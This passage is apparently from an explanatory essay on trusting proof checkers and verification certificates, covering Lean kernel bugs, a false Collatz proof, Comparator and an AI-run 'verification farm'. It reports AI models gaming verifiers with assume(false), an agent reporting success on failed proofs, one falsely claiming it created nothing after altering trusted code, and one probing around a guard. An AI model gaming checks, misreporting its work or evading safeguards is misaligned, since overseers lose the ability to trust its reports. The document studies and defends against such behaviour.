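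*TorchLean* (2026) describes neural networks in Lean and includes a proof that interval bound propagation is sound. This method, the simplest kind of bound propagation, tracks only a lowest and highest value for each unit. TorchLean also contains a basic version of the straight-line method and can check certificates produced by other programs. Work to reproduce all of alpha-beta-CROWN in Lean, including its search, was still in progress when the paper appeared in February.

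### A competition without certificates

The annual neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP, does not require a certificate for a "no" verdict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a requirement a longer-term goal and cites growing research on proofs, including work by the developers of NeuralSAT, one of the competing verifiers.

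In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. But the organisers usually did not know the correct answers in advance. If two verifiers disagreed, the one that answered "yes" had to supply a valid input. If it could not, the organisers accepted the "no". A wrong "no" therefore lost points only if another verifier found an input that refuted it.

Even a "yes" can be hard to judge when the output is very close to the forbidden region, because different programs round differently. The organisers ran every submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the input still got its points, but the result did not count against verifiers that had answered "no".

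Two sets of test problems aim to expose wrong answers from verifiers. SoundnessBench hides forbidden outputs where the usual search methods rarely find them. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks. These tests can reveal that a verifier is faulty, but they cannot confirm its answer about a new network.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the regular track. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, answering "no" on 1,982 of them, and gave one incorrect result. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and another verifier, nnenum, had 58, although these figures include "yes" answers given without a valid input. SobolBox answered "no" 204 times, but its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound" because they rely on samples of the network's outputs.

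Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months. It had no incorrect results.

Certificate checking still has to scale to much larger networks. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The largest network used to test the Imandra checker had 137 ReLUs.

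### What an accepted certificate leaves to be trusted

An accepted certificate shows that one list of equations and inequalities has no solution. To conclude that the network in the car brakes when it should, the engineers still have to trust:

- The checker and whatever runs it. For Marabou's original checker, this means the C++ code, its compiler and its rounded arithmetic. For the verified checker, it means Imandra, which both accepted the soundness proof and runs the program.
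- The rules for lemmas, if the certificate uses any. A wrong rule could justify a limit that the network does not respect.
- The program that turns the network and its specification into equations. If it misreads a weight, the certificate is about a different network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof to this step.
- The preprocessing, unless the checker compares the certificate with the question as it stood before any simplification.
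- The description of the input region. Marabou's questions set fixed limits on each input, but the braking distance, 0.2v + v²/16, follows a curve. The engineers can divide the speeds into narrow bands and use the longest braking distance in each. For speeds from 19 to 20 metres per second, the network then has to brake for any obstacle within 29 metres, although 26.4 metres would be enough at 19. If they used the shortest distance instead, the certificate would leave out some inputs on which the car has to brake. They can prove in a proof assistant that the bands cover the whole curve.
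- The entries in the braking guarantee's inventory that no certificate about the network can remove: the rounding in the car's processor, the match with the installed network, the specification and the world model.

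## Who checks the checker?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Extensive testing had found no exception. Both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted the invalid proof because each program had a bug.

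The two bugs were unrelated. According to de Moura, the official kernel left part of certain data-type definitions unchecked. Nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. The proof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developer had fixed the nanoda bug a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix within an hour.

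Kumar is a co-author of Candle, the verified clone of HOL Light, and used the disproof to publicise his company, which relies on Candle. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. But few people will read a proof with millions of lines, so the checker has to reject one that cheats by itself. Engineers can guard against bugs in the checker by running several checkers or by proving one of them sound.

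### Several independent checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena compares checkers for Lean on a shared set of tests. According to the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, the Arena had five separate checkers in February 2026. By late November it had 36, including some written in Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

The tests include 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean (a checker written in Lean) reject all of them, but nine other checkers accept at least one. Some of the tests are based on past bugs, including the one behind the Collatz disproof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes another false proof, which nanoda accepted until its developer fixed the bug. A proof file supplies rules for calculating with each data type, and a checker has to derive the rules itself and compare the two versions. If it mistakenly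 compares the supplied rules with themselves, it will accept any rules. A perfect score therefore shows that a checker avoids known mistakes, but is weaker evidence that it avoids unknown ones.

Two days before de Moura published his account, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda had missed this one too. De Moura then reported evidence for second checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

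The two statements are compatible. Paulson was writing about errors that checkers had caught in practice, while those Selsam described came from a deliberate search. There may also have been few errors to catch before. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. For engineers deciding whether to run a second checker, Selsam's result matters more than the scarcity of earlier catches, because these were real flaws in a widely used kernel and nanoda would have rejected a proof that relied on them alone.

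Even the latest version of Lean4lean at the time would not have stopped the Collatz disproof. Its code for data types is a translation of the official kernel's code and contained the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation" for this reason.

### How much a second checker helps

Suppose two checkers each miss 1 in 100 false proofs, and both check the same 10,000 false proofs. The first misses 100 of them. If the checkers fail independently, the second misses only 1 of those 100, so the pair misses 1 in 10,000.

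Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses are shared, perhaps because both programmers misunderstood the same rule. Then 20 false proofs pass both checkers, or about 1 in 500. (The other 80 misses of each checker add less than one more by chance.) Two checkers still let through only a fifth as many false proofs as one, but that is 20 times as many as in the first calculation. A third checker that also misses those 20 hardly helps.

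John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one missile-defence specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Most programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, far more than independent failures would produce.

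Similarly, of the nine Arena checkers that accept an invalid proof, six accept the same one. Judging by their names, some of the six are versions of the same checker, but at least four separate projects seem to have made this mistake. The test apparently concerns nested data types, which Lean's official kernel also got wrong.

These calculations assume that false proofs arrive at random, but an adversary looks for a proof that passes every checker. The Collatz disproof got past two programs with different authors, different programming languages and unrelated bugs. According to the Lean release notes (2026), the nature of the kernel's bug let the same proof exploit an unrelated bug in another checker. Independence gives much less protection in such a case. Each added checker multiplies the odds against an accidental failure, but if an attacker needs a week to find a usable flaw in one checker,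 and the flaws can be combined, defeating five checkers takes only about five weeks.

AI is also making this work faster. In the week before the Collatz bug became public, Lean's developers (2026) fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so it did not affect people who used Lean's recommended method for checking dishonest proofs. The LessWrong post proposes a bet that within a year, a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers.

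### What a soundness proof can show

A proof about the checker itself can rule out programming mistakes that nobody has found yet. It can establish two things:

- The checker follows the rules. If it accepts a proof of S, then S can be derived from the axioms by the rules of the logic.
- The logic is sound. Every statement that can be derived in this way is true in some mathematical structure, called a model, in which the axioms are true and "false" is not.

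In the Collatz bug, the program failed to follow the rules. A proof that covers only the program would rule out such bugs, but it could not reassure someone who doubted the logic.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about the logic. It states that a consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that someone uses a logic L to prove that a checker for L is sound:

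1. The checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so it never accepts a proof of 0 = 1.
2. The checker accepts every correct proof in L. (This, too, has a proof in L.)
3. There is therefore no proof of 0 = 1 in L, so L is consistent.
4. L has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this is possible only if L is inconsistent.

Such a proof would not reassure a sceptic anyway, because an inconsistent logic can also prove that it is consistent. Anyone who wants to prove a logic sound therefore has to assume something the logic cannot prove, or settle for a weaker logic.

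In 2006, Harrison used HOL Light to verify its own logic and a description of its kernel's code, excluding the kernel's rules for definitions. In ordinary HOL Light, he proved the consistency of the logic without the axiom that there are infinitely many individuals. He then added an axiom that provides a much larger type to prove the consistency of the full logic. According to *Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021), Harrison was the first to verify an implementation of a HOL kernel in HOL itself.

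### Verified checkers before con-leche

Jared Davis built the prover Milawa, completed in 2009, around a series of checkers. The first, which is small and simple, checked a proof that a second, more capable checker accepts only statements that the first could also prove. The second then did the same for a third, and so on. This removed the later checkers from the trusted base, although users still had to trust the first checker and the system that ran it. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL4 that Milawa is sound down to the machine code.

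Candle builds on a similar result for HOL. Nipkow and Roßkopf report that Kumar and colleagues formalized the whole logic, including the rules for definitions that Harrison had left out. Kumar and colleagues then proved the logic sound and produced a verified kernel in machine code. The soundness theorem assumes a set theory large enough to contain a model of HOL, which HOL4 cannot prove to exist. Paulson, who prefers small kernels to stored proofs, calls Candle the ultimate choice for people who care most about soundness.

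Nipkow and Roßkopf verified a checker for Isabelle's stored proofs. They did not try to verify Isabelle's own kernel, which its developers have optimised for speed. The kernel is multithreaded, for example, and this once caused a soundness bug. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is provable in Isabelle's basic logic. This doesn't show that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle and their proof needs no extra assumption.

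A reader has to understand the definition of the logic, which takes about 300 lines, but not the checker. The rest of the formal development, including the checker and its soundness proof, takes nearly 10,000 lines. A further 150 lines of unverified code convert Isabelle's data into the checker's format. This code also prevents circular proofs by adding each theorem to the list of permitted axioms only after the checker has accepted it.

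The checker was too slow for everyday use. It took 25 minutes to check 55,000 lines of set theory and 26 minutes to check 10,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, the version most people use. Those 10,000 lines are about 12% of the main Isabelle/HOL library. Nipkow and Roßkopf blame inefficient data structures, which slow the checker down as the number of defined constants and types grows.

In the MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a type checker for Rocq in Rocq and proved that it follows a formal description of Rocq's logic. They had to assume that every calculation in the logic eventually ends. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so if Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove the assumption, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

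Carneiro began lean4lean with a similar aim. *Lean4Lean* explains that Lean is designed for proving as well as programming, so people can verify a kernel written in it. Lean4lean runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, but its soundness proof is unfinished. In August 2026 the proof did not yet cover data types, where lean4lean shared the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks trying to complete this part would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the verification to be finished within a few months.

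### con-leche and con-ron

Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, did not want to wait for lean4lean. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a simple version of set theory. Each proof the program accepted would then come with its own evidence, even if the program had a bug. After a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner gave up on it because the evidence took too much work to produce. For example, before simplifying an expression such as f(a), the program had to confirm again that f was a function and that a was a permitted input.

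The attempt produced a useful tool that can build any data type Lean allows from five basic ones, with proofs that the result follows the expected rules. Paulson had recommended this kind of construction instead of putting complicated data types in the kernel.

Breitner then returned to the idea of proving a checker sound once and for all. The result, con-leche, became part of Lean's standard distribution in October 2026. De Moura calls it the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Since no model can make "false" true, the theorem implies that con-leche never accepts a proof of "false".

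The theorem assumes that this set theory is consistent. Its design follows earlier work by Carneiro. *Lean4Lean* says that work showed Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory, is consistent together with n inaccessible cardinals for each whole number n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building sets from smaller ones. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such sizes exist.

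Although con-leche is verified, it used about 17 minutes of processor time in the Arena's test on Mathlib, half as much as the official kernel. De Moura reports that it finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. It declines some inputs that it does not support, including six valid proofs in the Arena. Declining valid proofs makes it less convenient but not less safe.

A fault in Lean's compiler could still make the running program differ from the one in the proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

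| Checker | What the proof shows | Extra assumption | System that checked the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's kernel | The logic is sound and the kernel follows it, apart from definitions | A much larger type, for the full logic | HOL Light |
| Candle | Every theorem is true, down to the machine code | A set theory that contains a model of HOL | HOL4 |
| Isabelle's verified checker | Accepted statements are provable in Isabelle's logic | None | Isabelle/HOL |
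| MetaRocq's checker | The checker follows a formal description of Rocq's logic | All calculations end | Rocq |
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | The set theory is consistent | Lean |
| con-ron | It follows con-leche's algorithm | The same as for con-leche | Lean |

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, and the exported file is about 62 gigabytes. Nobody could read it all in a day, so confidence in the result depended at first on the proof checkers.

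Sutherland published results the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Con-leche accepted the whole file, which contains almost 1.5 million definitions and theorems, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules of the library, but five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. Con-leche also confirmed that the theorem in the file was the one stated in Mathlib.

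The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean declined the proof because it used a data type they did not support, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Each such change to the program also requires updating its soundness proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers. They pointed out that the soundness proofs also answer the concern that Lean's logic might be flawed. More checkers for the same logic could not have done this, because they would all have accepted a proof that exploited such a flaw.

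*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) connects Lean's logic with set theory even more closely. It shows that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a statement, and so can the claim that the braking network gives the right output for every reading in a finite list. For these statements, trusting Lean's logic means trusting an extension of ZFC, the axioms most mathematicians already use.

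### The remaining circle

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let through a false proof. For con-leche to accept a false theorem, its code would need a soundness bug, and the soundness proof would have to hide that bug by exploiting a flaw in the official kernel. This is unlikely to happen by accident. It is harder to rule out when an AI wrote both the code and the proof, although Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

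Other checkers can check the soundness proof. The Arena's tests include a 669-megabyte file called "con-leche", apparently an export of con-leche's own development. Nanoda and lean4lean both accept it. Con-leche does too, but that is little evidence of soundness, since a checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own soundness. Nanoda's acceptance is the most useful because its code is independent of the official kernel's.

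Nipkow and Roßkopf faced the same problem when they used Isabelle to verify a checker for Isabelle. They considered it inevitable, because one has to trust some prover to start with, and suggested moving their proof to the verified HOL prover by Kumar and colleagues. Someone could do the same for con-leche by repeating its soundness proof in Candle. A mistake would then go undetected only if two kernels with different logics both accepted it, and one of those kernels has been verified in a third system, HOL4. But people would still have to read the theorem in both systems to make sure it describes the same checker and means what they think it means.

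## What changes when an AI writes the proofs?

Until recently, proof checkers mainly had to catch honest mistakes. A mathematician might overlook a case or run into a bug in a tactic, but had no reason to look for flaws in the checker. An AI system may learn to exploit such flaws if its training rewards every proof that the checker accepts, even invalid ones.

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 happens to trigger a flaw that lets a false proof through. A mathematician who submits 100 proofs has a 0.1% chance of triggering it. A training run with ten million attempts will trigger it about 100 times, and each reward makes the model more likely to trigger it again.

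The Lean Language Reference uses the words "honest" and "malicious" for these two situations. A proof attempt is honest if its goal is a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes. Malicious code is meant to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and the manual puts all unreviewed AI-written proofs in this category. An earlier 2026 version of the manual called the strictest check necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. The current version recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious.

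### Evidence of cheating

Philipp lists several cases in which AI systems passed a verifier without doing the work. Two of them involve Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust. Verus has a command, `assume`, that makes it take a statement for granted. Programmers use it as a placeholder while a proof is unfinished. The model behind AlphaVerus, a system that writes verified programs, learned to use it like this:

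```
fn brake(v: u32, d: u32) -> (b: bool)
    ensures d <= braking_distance(v) ==> b
{
    assume(false);
    false
}
```

This function never brakes, although its second line specifies that it will brake within the braking distance. Verus accepts it because every statement follows from "false", including the one on that line. AutoVerus, a similar system, rejected 12% of its own candidate proofs as unsafe, though this figure doesn't show how many were attempts to cheat. In one of Philipp's earlier projects, a coding agent made failing proofs pass by adding an assumption and still reported success.

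Models have cheated in the easiest way, by adding a line with `assume`, which a filter can block by searching for that word. Exploiting a bug in the proof checker is much harder. By December 2026, Breitner had seen no AI agent try this in Lean unasked, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Nobody knows whether stronger models under more pressure would try to exploit bugs in the kernel.

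AI models can find such bugs. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes three ways to prove "false" that Daniel Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. One required overflowing a 32-bit counter on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which no honest author would do by accident. Another produced a false proof that nanoda also accepted. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from strangers but not to those who only check their own. Breitner's observation is therefore some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it is a poor reason to rely on a checker that cannot withstand them.

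### Lean's procedure for untrusted proofs

Lean offers four levels of checking. Each catches everything that the previous one does, and more.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Catches an unfinished proof of the current theorem, and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Catches unfinished proofs of earlier theorems, and extra axioms |
| `lean4checker` | Catches theorems that a program added without asking the kernel |
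| Comparator | Catches code that changes what the statement means, and protects the user's machine |

In May 2025, Jason Rute proposed the main idea behind the last level in a Zulip discussion. One party writes the theorem, an untrusted party supplies the proof, and a tool confirms that both parties' files contain the same theorem. Lean's developers later built Comparator to judge AI-written proofs in a mathematics competition.

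Suppose that a car maker wants a proof about the braking network from a supplier's AI. Its engineers write a challenge file with the theorem, using `sorry` in place of a proof:

```
import BrakingModel

theorem brakes_in_time (v d : Nat) (hv : v ≤ 250)
    (hd : d ≤ brakingDistance v) : network v d = true := sorry
```

Here v is the speed in tenths of a metre per second and d is the distance in tenths of a metre. The imported file defines the braking distance and the network, including its weights. The supplier returns a solution file that contains the same theorem with a proof. The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* describes how the tool then checks it:

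1. **Build.** Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits the files that a program can change. Compiling a Lean file can run any code its author put there, including code that rewrites the challenge.
2. **Export.** Another program, also in the sandbox, writes out the compiled theorems and proofs as data. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files because they go straight into its memory, where a specially made file could do harm.
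3. **Compare.** Comparator confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition that it depends on. If the supplier had redefined `network` as a function that always returns "true", the theorem would look the same, but this step would reject it.
4. **Check the axioms.** The proof may use only the axioms on a list that the engineers supply, normally Lean's standard three. This catches unfinished proofs, because `sorry` counts as an axiom.
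5. **Replay.** The kernel checks the whole solution again from the beginning, without relying on anything that happened during compilation. Users can have nanoda check it too.

The list of axioms also excludes proofs that use `native_decide` or `bv_decide`. Philipp mentions a project in which AI agents use these commands to prove in Lean that Microsoft's cryptographic code is correct, so part of that check relies on Lean's compiler. A supplier who wants to pass Comparator has to make the kernel do the calculations, which can be much slower.

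### What Comparator and `lake check` still trust

Lean's documentation lists the conditions under which Comparator's verdict holds:

- The challenge file, everything it imports and the project's configuration are trustworthy.
- Nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, since that could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox works, and so do the operating system and hardware beneath it.
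- The kernel is correct or, if nanoda also runs, at least one of the two is.

Comparator and the export program also belong on the list. The condition about the kernel has failed in practice. According to the Lean Language Reference, some of the kernel bugs that developers fixed in the summer of 2026 also affected proofs checked through Comparator.

Lean 4.35.0 added a command, `lake check`, that makes it easier to use several kernels. De Moura explains that the command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted instead of giving a wrong answer. Users still have to trust the sandbox, the export program and their own reading of the theorem. They also have to trust that no false proof can pass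 all the kernels.

`lake check` rechecks a project, while `lake comparator` compares it with a challenge. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland used a challenge that contained five theorems and imported only Mathlib. Its exported file was 351 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of the exported proof. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definition of the hypothesis. `lake comparator` was still running when Sutherland last updated the page, but con-leche had already made the same comparison.

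None of this helps if nobody checks that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it does.

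Letting an AI write the challenge would defeat the purpose. In a discussion of Comparator in the Zulip Chat Archive, Henrik Böving said it is an easy trap to generate challenge files from an untrusted source such as an AI. A similar problem arises when a challenge leaves a definition for the AI to fill in. Suppose the engineers ask for a statement X, meant to be "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X. An AI can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial, and Comparator accepts it. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution fills in a definition.

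### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Comparator in *FrontierMath Erdős* to measure how well AI systems solve open problems. Their test has 68 conjectures, most by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were all open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. There is no answer key, so the scores depend entirely on the proof checking.

Each attempt ran in two containers, isolated environments without network access. The AI worked in one, where it could run any command. Comparator ran in the other with a clean copy of Lean. Only the text of the AI's solution passed between them, so it made no difference if the AI altered its own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the conjecture. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the components that still had to be trusted were the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox.

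With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. Bloom worked through these solutions and wrote informal explanations, which is separate evidence that the proofs contain real mathematics and do not exploit a flaw in Lean.

### Philipp's verification farm

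Comparator protects the final check of a proof. In November 2026, Philipp described a "verification farm" that applies the same distrust to a whole software project. AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, write all the specifications, proofs and code. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but no human reviews the code or proofs.

The farm's main products are checkers for solver certificates. For each certificate format, the work proceeds as follows:

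1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle/HOL. It defines what the solver's problem means and which steps a certificate may contain.
2. The human checks that the specification says what it should, and other agents search for counterexamples. Each counterexample becomes a permanent test.
3. The specification is now frozen: a program blocks changes by the agents who work from it. If they find it unworkable, they can report the problem with evidence but cannot edit the file.
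4. Agents prove in Isabelle that a checker following the specification is sound, and Isabelle generates a slow reference checker from the definitions.
5. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
6. A separate agent repeats every test and proof from a clean start. An agent's evidence about its own work does not count.

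SAT, SMT and answer-set certificates each have two checkers. Fixed-size integers and floating-point numbers have only one.

Every product comes with a trust manifest, which lists what its users still have to trust and gives a reason for each entry. The entries include unproved assumptions, programs that read input files, and code that prints the verdict. The manifest resembles seL4's published assumptions, but a program checks part of it against the code and reports an error if it finds an assumption missing from the manifest.

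### What the farm certified

Verus relies on the SMT solver z3, so the fast checkers at first depended on z3 too, even though the farm was supposed to treat it as untrusted. The agents therefore modified z3 to produce a certificate whenever it reports that a formula has no solution. They also built a tool that checks the last step of Verus's translation of programs into formulas.

Philipp tested this on 20 Rust packages, consisting of the three fast checkers and 17 example programs. Verus sent z3 a total of 3,726 queries for them. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and the checker for fixed-size integers confirmed the other 16 answers. The extra checks took 1,345 seconds, about as long as Verus itself.

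The farm also certifies answers from clingo, a solver for answer-set programs. These programs are lists of rules, and the solver looks for sets of facts that fit them, called answer sets. Security analysts can describe possible attacks on a system as rules, so that "no attack exists" becomes "no answer set exists". Of 15,693 runs, 15,662 produced a proof that both checkers accepted, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

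The verified checkers are also fast. On large SAT certificates, the Rust checker was about as fast as the unverified lrat-trim and roughly eight times as fast as cake_lpr. But users of the Rust checker have to trust a compiler, unlike users of cake_lpr.

Philipp found soundness bugs in three proof checkers and five solvers by comparing the new checkers with existing tools. One of the three checkers accepted a "proof" with no justification that a solvable formula had no solution. Another bug made z3 report that no set B contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November, and the developers of z3 and clasp, the search program inside clingo, fixed several of them within three days.

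### What left the trusted base and what stayed

| | Left the trusted base | Stayed in it |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers | z3, for every certified query; clasp; the SAT solver CaDiCaL | None |
| Translation | Verus's last step, into formulas for z3 | Verus's earlier steps and its library; the program that expands answer-set rules |
| Checking | Certificates and the code that reads them | Code that reads the original problem and prints the verdict |
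| Agents' work | Most code; all tests and reports | Specifications and their copies in Verus |
| Other tools | None | Isabelle's kernel and code generator; compilers; the tools that enforce the farm's rules |

The human reviews about 5,100 lines of specifications, far fewer than the almost 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. But the trusted base also includes up to 8,500 lines of code that no human has read. This code reads problems and prints verdicts, and Philipp relies on second implementations and tests to check it.

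Philipp had 18 deliberate errors planted in the program that reads problems about fixed-size integers and floating-point numbers. The agents' own tests missed 15 of them, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". In the braking example, such an error could allow a proof about the wrong limit to be accepted as a certificate. The agents then wrote 101 new tests, which caught all 18 errors.

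Independent review found a more serious fault in the description of Verus's intermediate language. Four of six reviews failed, although the agents' tool had reported complete success each time. In one case, two programs interpreted the same symbol differently, and the farm certified a false result. Philipp concludes that agents produce plausible evidence for incorrect work, and that only checks they cannot influence count as evidence. The data do not show whether the agents were cheating or making honest mistakes.

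### The red-team test and the farm's limits

Philipp then tested the farm's defences with a fixed set of planted defects, each designed to get a false claim accepted. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the unverified programs that enforce the farm's rules had six gaps. After Philipp closed them, a repeat of the test caught every planted defect. This shows that the repairs work against known attacks, but not that they would stop new ones.

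An earlier plan to let AI agents freely attack the farm failed because the models' safeguards blocked or stopped the work. Before then, one agent changed a trusted part of the code but stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

All the agents belong to one family of models, and nearly all are the same model. Philipp calls their reviews independent because the agents could not see each other's output, but the agents may still share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's human programmers did. Shared blind spots matter more for specifications and reviews than for proofs, which different kernels and solvers check. Using a model from a second family for one agent in each pair would help.

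The perfect score on 3,726 queries is also weak evidence about results on other people's software. Philipp's example programs came from a Verus tutorial and an agent's survey of Verus's features, and the rest of the test material was the farm's own checkers. The SMT checkers read only the kinds of formula that Verus produces.

Even a frozen specification and a correct proof leave some behaviour unconstrained. The SAT checker's specification requires that it never accept a false certificate. A checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider would still meet this requirement, so reviewers have to notice what the specification omits.

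The farm's most avoidable weakness is that its rule-enforcing tools run under the same user account as the agents. An agent could therefore deliberately alter both a protected file and the record that protects it. Even a cooperative agent, trying to clean up after a test, looked for a way around one of the guards until a permission check outside the farm stopped it. Philipp leaves stronger separation to future work. Adamczewski and Bloom already had it in a simpler setting, where their AI systems never had access to the container that judged the proofs.

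## What must be trusted beneath the checker?

A computer runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code that people read or prove correct. The machine code depends on a runtime, libraries, an operating system and a processor. A fault in the compiler or any of these can make a sound checker print "accepted" for a false proof. *QED at Large* repeats Kumar's distinction between parts that have a formal model, such as a processor, and parts that have none, such as a linker or an operating system. Engineers have to trust that the models are accurate and that the other parts work.

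### Corrupted compilers

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how a compiler can hide malicious code that appears in no source file. His target was the Unix program that checks passwords at login. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the result.
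3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the new compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler. The same method would work against a proof checker, because the compiler could recognise the checker's source and produce a checker that accepts any proof containing a certain name. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from untrusted code. He added that an attacker could also use an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that attacks become harder to detect at lower levels.

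Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose that A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code, and A's makers say they built A by compiling s with an earlier build of the same source. The test needs another compiler, T, which can be slow and can come from anywhere:

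1. Compile s with T. The result, X, contains different instructions from A, because T generates code in its own way, but X should behave as s prescribes.
2. Compile s with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A contains no hidden code, A and Y are identical, because both are what a compiler that follows s produces from s. Otherwise, Y will differ from A unless T inserts the same hidden code. An attacker therefore has to corrupt T too, without knowing which compiler the testers will choose as T.

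The test requires that s always produces the same output from the same input and that T implements the language as s requires. Wheeler found that many organisations could not rebuild their own compilers exactly, because they had not recorded everything that affected the result. He still made the test work on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. Passing the test shows only that A corresponds to s. If s contains a mistake or an openly malicious line, so does A, and people still have to find it by reading s.

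### Compilers with proofs

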